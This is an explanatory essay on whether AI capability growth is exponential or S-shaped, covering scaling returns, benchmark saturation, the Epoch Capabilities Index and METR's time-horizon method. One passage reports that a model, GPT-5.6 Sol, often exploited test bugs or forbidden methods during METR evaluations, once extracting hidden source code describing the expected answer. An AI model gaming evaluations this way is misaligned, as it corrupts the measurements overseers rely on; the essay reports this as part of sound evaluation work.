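# Is AI progress exponential or S-shaped, and when will the returns to scaling level off?

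## Growth curves and the AI training pipeline

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. People use them to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Their abilities have improved quickly since about 2019, while developers multiplied the computing power ("compute") used to train them. Some forecasters expect this improvement to continue as an exponential, or as something steeper. Others think it is the early part of an S-curve, which looks much like an exponential at first and then flattens. Their disagreement rests on a narrower question about scaling: how much capability will improve with another tenfold increase in compute or data, and when those gains will level off.

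The shape of the curve matters for forecasts because an exponential and an S-curve that agree to within a few per cent today can differ tenfold in seven years. It also matters for policy because laws, safety tests and power plants take years to prepare, and a government that prepares for the wrong curve will find out late.

### Four curves

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage in each period. The formula is y = a·e^(rt), where a is the starting value, r is the growth rate, t is time and e is a constant equal to about 2.718. If a is 1 and r is about 0.69 per year, the quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and reaches 1,024 after ten years.

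The standard S-curve is the logistic, which Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of population growth: y = K/(1 + e^(-r(t - t0))). K is the ceiling and t0 is the date of the inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest and the curve is at half its ceiling. An exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every year has r = 0.69. A logistic with the same r and starting value and a ceiling of 100 has yearly values of 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3, 56.4, 72.1, 83.8 and 91.2. After three years the logistic is only 7% below the exponential. It reaches its inflection point of 50 after 6.6 years, when the exponential is at 99.

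A logistic curve is nearly exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) writes its growth rate as a term proportional to the current level, minus a correction proportional to the square of that level. The correction is negligible at first, cancels half of the first term at half the ceiling, and cancels all of it at the ceiling. The usual example is an epidemic, in which infections multiply until few people remain to infect. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on AI forecasts, also uses this example.

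A power law has the formula y = a·x^p, where x can be time, compute or anything else that grows. Each doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, 2^p. If x counts years, a is 1 and p is 2, y is 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in the first five years and 100 in the tenth. The absolute gains get larger every year, while the percentage growth falls from 300% in the second year to 23% in the tenth. When p is between 0 and 1, each additional unit of x also adds less to y than the one before. With p = 1/2, for example, compute of 1, 4, 16 and 64 gives y values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so quadrupling compute only doubles y. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or compute, often take this form with a much smaller p.

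In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises. Ord takes his example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing the research that makes chips faster. Each doubling of chip speed would double the speed of the researchers and so halve the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so a speed that starts at 1 reaches 2, 4 and 8 at years 2, 3 and 3.5. The formula is y = 4/(4 - t), with t in years, a hyperbola that goes to infinity at year 4. Presumably no real process does that, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it; the formula would stop fitting at some earlier date. Some superexponential growth never becomes infinite. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% takes a quantity from 100 to 110, 132 and 172, and the rate can keep rising this way forever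 without the quantity reaching infinity at any date.

Most of these growth curves come from one equation, in which the speed of growth is proportional to the current level raised to some power m. Growth is linear if m is 0, a power law if m is between 0 and 1 (quadratic if m is 1/2), exponential if m is 1, and hyperbolic if m is greater than 1. The curves differ in how strongly the current level affects further growth, and in whether some limit slows it.

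### Logarithmic axes

An ordinary axis spaces 10, 20 and 30 evenly because they differ by equal amounts, while a logarithmic axis spaces 1, 10 and 100 evenly because each is ten times the last. On a chart with time along the bottom and a logarithmic scale up the side, exponential growth is a straight line, superexponential growth curves upwards and logistic growth flattens. A power law is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

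The logarithmic scale also changes when a logistic seems to slow. In the series with a ceiling of 100, percentage growth falls from the start (98%, 96%, 93%, 86%, 76%). On ordinary axes, the same series appears to speed up until the seventh year, when the absolute gain peaks at 17. Two people can therefore look at the same numbers and disagree in good faith about whether growth has started to slow.

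Many AI charts since 2024 put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The best known come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They plot accuracy on a mathematics exam against compute, and the points rise steadily from left to right. Ord warned in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) that readers were misjudging such charts. Charts of Moore's law, the long rise in the number of transistors on a chip, put the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, so a straight line makes the growth look slower than it is. When the logarithmic scale is on the compute axis, a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

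### One record, several shapes

To illustrate the effect, suppose a developer quadruples its training compute every year, and each quadrupling adds 10 points to some open-ended capability score. That growth rate is close to the real one, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts at about fourfold a year for the largest training runs over the last decade.

| Year | Compute | Score | Points per added unit of compute |
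|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 30 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 64 | 40 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 256 | 50 | 0.05 |

The score follows a straight line when plotted against time or the logarithm of compute. It rises steeply and then goes almost flat when plotted against compute itself, because the last 10 points took 64 times as much extra compute as the first 10.

The units of the score can change the shape of the curve just as much. If every 10 points stands for a doubling of some underlying quantity, such as the length of task the system can manage, the same five years of scores become 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. That quantity grows exponentially with time and in proportion to the square root of compute. Ord gives the real example of chess programs, whose strength has risen along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the usual rating for players. Elo is the logarithm of a strength figure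 that gives the odds of winning, so the same record is exponential when measured in odds.

The choice of scale affects how researchers label their fits. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares growth curves fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability). An "exponential" in that comparison is therefore a double exponential in hours, and a straight line is what most people would call exponential growth.

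Steady exponential growth in compute therefore doesn't determine how capability grows. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that on the same compute trend, capability could grow anywhere from linearly, if each new ability requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, to exponentially, if each requires a constant additional amount.

### Three meanings of "levelling off"

Sometimes "leveling off" means only that models are reaching a test's maximum score. OpenAI noted in 2024 that leading models did so well on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, that the scores no longer distinguished them. Scores on any test capped at 100% eventually flatten. Forethought describes the typical plot of scores against compute, on a logarithmic axis, as an S-curve that is nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. The flat top comes from the test, and a harder one might show the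 same models still improving.

Others mean that capability is growing more slowly per year. This sense matters most outside the field, and the word "plateau" is best reserved for a lasting fall in that yearly rate.

The phrase can also mean that capability grows less per unit of compute, but people tend to confuse two versions of this claim. The gain from each *added* unit has been shrinking all along. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), also by Ord, estimates that GPT-3 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again, for improvements that users could plainly notice. Progress stayed fast because budgets multiplied. It would be more serious if the gain from each *multiplication* of compute, which is what "returns to scaling" refers to, also shrank.

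Yearly progress can slow while returns to scaling hold steady, and it can hold steady while returns fall. If the invented developer goes from quadrupling its compute each year to doubling it, the score rises by 5 points a year instead of 10, even though each quadrupling still adds 10 points. If returns then halve, so that a quadrupling adds only 5 points, the developer could still gain 10 points a year by raising compute sixteenfold annually. A chart of the score over time would not show the fall in returns, although the developer could hardly sustain that spending. Predicting when progress will plateau therefore requires estimating future budgets as well as returns.

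Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. Developers then get more from the same chips, but on Ord's reading the curve keeps its shape, so if equal gains in quality took exponentially more compute before, they still do, from a lower starting point.

### From text to a finished answer

Developers spend compute at several stages of building and running a model, and the returns can level off at one stage but not at another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements before January 2025 came largely from bigger models and more data and compute in the first stage, while improvements since then have come increasingly from later stages.

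The first stage is pretraining. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

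To go beyond imitation, developers need a way to score answers that nobody has written in advance. One source of scores is a reward model. In the procedure that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to a question, people rank or compare them, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Its predictions then stand in for human judgement, and their quality depends on the comparisons it was trained on. Those comparisons are expensive to collect, and *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) names the large number of human labels as an obstacle to wider use.

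The alternative is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by running a unit test on the model's code or comparing the final answer of a calculation with the known one. This requires neither a person to judge each answer nor a model trained to imitate that judgment. It works only where someone can write the check, which is why it was used first in mathematics and programming.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy model, generates answers and receives a score for each. Training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the score comes from a reward model, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy model close to its starting point. This stage can improve answers a lot without a larger model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the 2022 InstructGPT work, in which people preferred the answers of models trained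 with human feedback to those of much larger base models. Developers of production systems repeat the cycle with new comparisons and updated reward models.

The model uses the remaining compute to answer questions. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* distinguishes this compute, which lets the model think for longer about a question, from the compute used for reinforcement learning in training, which teaches it better ways to reason. OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, show how much extra compute for answering can raise scores. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training in reasoning, solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

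Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a few months after its predecessor, o1, scored 32%. But Forethought points out that the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and that OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the puzzles. Ord estimated that better chips and algorithms cut costs by a factor of about 4 a year. At that rate, closing a thousandfold cost gap would take roughly five years.

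## How the yardstick shapes the curve

Most claims about the pace of AI progress start from test scores. These are usually percentages, which flatten near 100% even if ability keeps rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are two attempts to build a scale without that ceiling. Each depends on its own choices, some of which change the slope or shape of the curve.

### Percentage scores

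Item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, captures the effect in one formula:

P = σ(a(θ - b))

P is the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly, θ is the test-taker's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The slope a measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and P is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

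Suppose a is 1, b is 0, and ability rises by one unit a year from -4 to 4. The expected score is then 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The score rises 3 points in the first year, 23 in each of the two middle years and 3 in the last. Someone who saw only the scores might report a breakthrough followed by a plateau, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

The formula also gives a benchmark's useful life when rearranged as ln(P/(1 - P)) = a(θ - b), where the left side is the log-odds of success. The log-odds rise from -2.94 at a score of 5% to +2.94 at 95%, which takes about 5.9/a units of ability. If ability grows by v units a year, the benchmark lasts 5.9/(a·v) years. That is nearly six years in the example, and two years if ability grows three times as fast. Doubling a would also halve the benchmark's life. A benchmark can therefore saturate quickly because models are improving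 fast or because its questions cover a narrow range of difficulty. Scores on a single benchmark can't distinguish the two, because the rate at which the log-odds rise depends only on the product of a and v.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which can make scores stall partway up. If half the questions have a difficulty of -4 and half a difficulty of 4, a model whose ability rises from -2 to 2 gains only about 12 points, from 44% to 56%, because it gets most of the easy half right and most of the hard half wrong throughout. A flat stretch in a benchmark's history may therefore come from a gap in the difficulty of its questions.

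FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went from launch to saturation in fourteen months. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best model scored about 5% in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. But these scores come from different problem sets. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with the 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026, after a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correct solutions are marked as failures when the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may account for some of the rise.

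ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full, shows how progress can appear to accelerate when it is measured in percentages. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best score at the March 2026 release was 0.5%. It later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The score rose by about 7 points a month up to July and about 24 points a month after that. In log-odds, it rose at nearly the same rate in both periods, roughly 1.1 and then 1.0 a month. Three scores can't establish a trend, but they show that the rate in percentage points can triple without any acceleration in log-odds.

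The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. On the same September day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features. ARC Prize treats 62.7%, from its standard harness, as the comparable figure. Switching harnesses raised the score by 6.4 in log-odds, more than the 5.8 difference between 0.5% and 62.7%.

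### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A saturated benchmark can't rank the best models, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which applies the item-response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is σ(α(C - D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the observed scores at once. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one link the two, so Epoch can place GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on one scale even if no single test could usefully compare them.

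Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 125.8 on that scale and o1 (December 2024) a score of 142.3. Epoch later gave GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

A straight line in ECI shows linear growth on a scale with no natural unit. Epoch chose both the zero and the size of a point by convention. If it added 100 to every score, the line would stay just as straight, but a 14-point gain from a score of 150 would shrink from 9% to under 6%. Percentage growth in ECI therefore has no meaning, and the index can't show whether capability is growing exponentially.

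Under the formula, each equal step in ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A steady rise in ECI therefore means exponential growth in those odds and an S-curve in the percentage score. But the factor differs between benchmarks, and the odds of passing a test don't measure how much useful work a model can do. The spacing between models also depends partly on the assumption that scores follow the same logistic shape on every benchmark. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently, though they would mostly stay in the same order.

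### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures the difficulty of tasks in hours of human work. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

The first component is a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks the result. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

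METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

Next, each AI model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a failure. It fits a separate logistic curve for each model:

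P = σ(β(log h - log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the item-response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is h·(1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is a little over an hour.

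Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic vertical axis and draws a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually needs less time, since AI systems tend to finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

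In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
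| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 (318–3,960) |

All rows except the last come from METR's (2026) release announcement for TH1.1. Those rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026).

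The doubling time depends on both the task suite and the starting year. To calculate it from 2019 onwards, METR kept the TH1 values for models released before 2023 because it hadn't rerun them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

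METR's new task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models hadn't changed. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. These changes lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and regards the new suite as an improvement overall. The choice of starting year affects the doubling time more than the choice of suite does, and judging whether the faster recent growth is a real break in the trend requires curve fitting.

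Errors in the human timings affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, and the line on the logarithmic chart would shift down but keep the same slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

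An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the line's slope. METR may have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the long tasks have estimated rather than measured times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. TH1.1 still has this weakness, since METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

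### Equal multiples and unequal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the assumed straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could bend but not slope downwards.

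In the fuller of the two versions, each task also has its own difficulty, which can differ from what its length predicts, and similar tasks can be harder or easier as a group. This version also allows for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would have all passes or all failures, but 83% did. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks.

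The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs only a small gain in ability to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger gain to move from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's chart shows the two jumps as the same size because both are tenfold.

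To test whether the flexible curve reflected a real pattern, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Both of their versions did better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the finding affects how to read the early part of METR's chart more than the latest points.

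It also doesn't overturn the exponential trend. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't build in the exponential pattern, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that pattern. When they plotted their estimates of latent ability instead of horizons, and rescaled them, the points almost coincided with METR's (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are unreliable. But like ECI, a scale of latent ability has no natural zero, and its intervals depend on the choice of a logistic curve.

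The problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range. If it rises more slowly there, horizons would lengthen quickly without much improvement in ability. If it rises faster, horizons could seem to stall while models kept improving.

### The ceiling of METR's suite

The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but TH1.1 contains no task longer than 30 hours. The best models now pass so many of the long tasks that few failures remain to determine the upper part of their curves, so the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The same difficulty was already visible at shorter task lengths, with earlier models and fewer tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong essay from December 2025, the pseudonymous writer shash42 noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on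 about 60% of one-to-two-hour tasks. Its estimated horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed every two-to-four-hour task and those failures pulled the fitted curve down.

Near the ceiling, even results on very easy tasks can move the estimate. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. In a technical note from March, METR (2026) changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

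The same note found that leaving out tasks with public descriptions or solutions cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the fall came from a handful of tasks in which models try to optimise machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of work. Most of the alternative statistical methods in the note gave shorter 50% horizons for recent models, usually within the published intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the statistical method.

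On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) obtained three very different readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods, in one case extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more such cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

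If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about four and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every 89 days. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

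These readings can't show a plateau or an acceleration. If a suite's longest tasks take 30 hours, a model with a true horizon of 20 hours might be hard to tell apart from one with a horizon of 100 hours.

### How realistic the tasks are

Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived to support the conclusions people draw from the chart, and that METR's human times come from a small and biased sample of its peers. METR concedes much of the first point. Replying to critics in a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), Kwa accepts that the tasks are better defined than most real work and require less background knowledge. A professional who already knows a code base may finish in much less time than METR's contractors, who have to learn it first. METR therefore compares the performance it measures to that of a new hire or freelancer.

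Automatic scoring probably overstates the models' abilities as well. Any task that a program can score could also be used for reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, and developers train heavily on such tasks. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Internal figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are consistent with this. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, which would correspond to a horizon of only a few hours.

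Kwa defends the chart as mainly a way to estimate the rate of improvement. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in timing have little effect on the long-run slope. He places much less weight on any single horizon, and says he doesn't know whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. This is a reasonable defence of the historical trend within software, but models could improve more slowly on messy work.

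Results from other fields give partial support. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to estimate horizons in areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. In some fields, human time is also a poor guide to difficulty. OpenAI found no relation between its models' success on freelance software jobs and the jobs' prices, which should roughly track the hours they take.

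The 50% threshold also limits what the chart can show about practical use. A developer who checks every result may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but some work needs success rates of 98% or more. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current task suite. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would never reach 99%, and its measured horizon would be zero.

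METR has since begun to test longer, messier work. Its November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

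## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

Three analyses from early 2026 fitted curves to AI capability data and reached different conclusions. One placed the inflection point of an S-curve in June 2025, another found that four quite different trends fit about equally well, and a third found that progress had sped up. Judging between them is easier if we know how far and how soon an S-curve departs from an exponential.

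### How large the gap is

Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, which it follows closely while it is far below its ceiling. In the notation used earlier, the matching exponential is E = K·e^(r(t - t0)). Dividing the logistic by it gives

y/E = 1 - y/K

The logistic therefore falls short of the exponential by the fraction y/K, the share of the ceiling it has already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the logistic is 10% below the exponential. The exponential is not twice as high as the logistic until the logistic reaches half the ceiling, its inflection point.

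| Doublings of the exponential before or after the inflection point | Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 11% | 1.1 |
| 2 before | 20% | 1.25 |
| 1 before | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 after | 67% | 3 |
| 2 after | 80% | 5 |
| 3 after | 89% | 9 |

METR's confidence intervals are wide compared with the shortfalls in the upper half of this table. On the current task suite, the lower end of the interval is 45% below the central estimate for GPT-5, 47% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model released at the inflection point would be 50% below the exponential, which is about as large as the uncertainty in its measurement.

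Several models provide more information than one, but less than they would if their estimates were independent. They all attempt the same tasks, so a few odd tasks can push several estimates in the same direction. A more basic problem is that analysts don't know the exponential's slope in advance. They estimate it from the same points, and a slightly flatter line accounts for much of the shortfall.

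Suppose eight models lie exactly on a logistic curve, with the last at the inflection point. They are spaced evenly in time, one doubling time apart, where the doubling time is that of the exponential the curve follows early on. An exponential fitted to these eight points has an R² of 0.994. It grows about 13% more slowly than the early exponential, and the last model is only 17% below the fitted value. METR's 2025 paper reported an R² of 0.98 for its exponential fit. An R² that high shows that growth was fast and fairly regular, but the first half of an S-curve can also produce it.

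Real measurements can be too imprecise to distinguish even between exponentials with different doubling times. GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out six months later. At METR's three doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, the horizon would have grown in those six months to about 410, 560 and 880 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 318 to 3,960 minutes, which includes all three.

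A distant ceiling is even harder to detect. Suppose horizons will level off at 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If the true value was close to 16 hours, the model had reached a tenth of the ceiling and was only 10% below the exponential. If the underlying doubling time were 131 days, horizons would reach the inflection point, at 80 hours, about 14 months later. Even then, METR's current task suite couldn't measure the slowdown, because it has no task longer than 30 hours.

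Epidemiologists had the same difficulty in 2020, even though everyone expected the epidemic to follow an S-curve. *Predication of Inflection Point and Outbreak Size of COVID-19 in New Epicentres* (2020) fitted logistic curves to case counts from 12 countries and regions, nine of which had already passed their inflection points. For the others, the paper described prediction as "very difficult" and reported wide error ranges, although its method used the shape of the curve from places where the epidemic was further along. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) tested the method on finished outbreaks in regions of China and found that the error depended on how much of the curve the data covered. AI forecasters have no completed example of the same process to use as a guide.

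### A sigmoid with a ceiling near three and a half hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, nevertheless argued that METR's record fits an S-curve well and that its inflection point has passed. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, objected that METR had tested its exponential properly against only two rivals, a straight line and a hyperbola. They took METR's horizons for 15 models that had been the most capable when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

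h = γ·σ(δ1·d + δ2)

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and the timing. The best fit has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and a mean squared error of 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as in METR's tables, the S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

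The S-curve's win is less decisive than it looks, because the comparison measures errors in raw time. On METR's original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. If a curve misses both by 30%, the squared error for GPT-5 is about 650 times as large. Models from before 2024 therefore hardly count, and the result mostly shows which curve comes closer to the newest few points. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where a 30% miss counts the same for every model. The sigmoid therefore had an advantage, because it was fitted by minimising the same errors it was scored on. It also had a third adjustable parameter.

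In the same comparison, Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible exponential. It includes the plain one as a special case, so it would do at least as well if both were fitted and scored on the same measure. But its error is 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they fitted it to the results of individual tasks and then scored it on horizons. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same models they had fitted them to, which they consider unavoidable with so few data points.

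Raw time is a questionable scale for capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if capability rose in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. That step added 399 minutes to the horizon, which had reached 320 minutes with Opus 4.5.

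The clearest test of the sigmoid is its ceiling, which must be twice the curve's height at the inflection point. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong listed METR's original-suite values as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve passing close to both would be at a little over 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling would be about 200 minutes.

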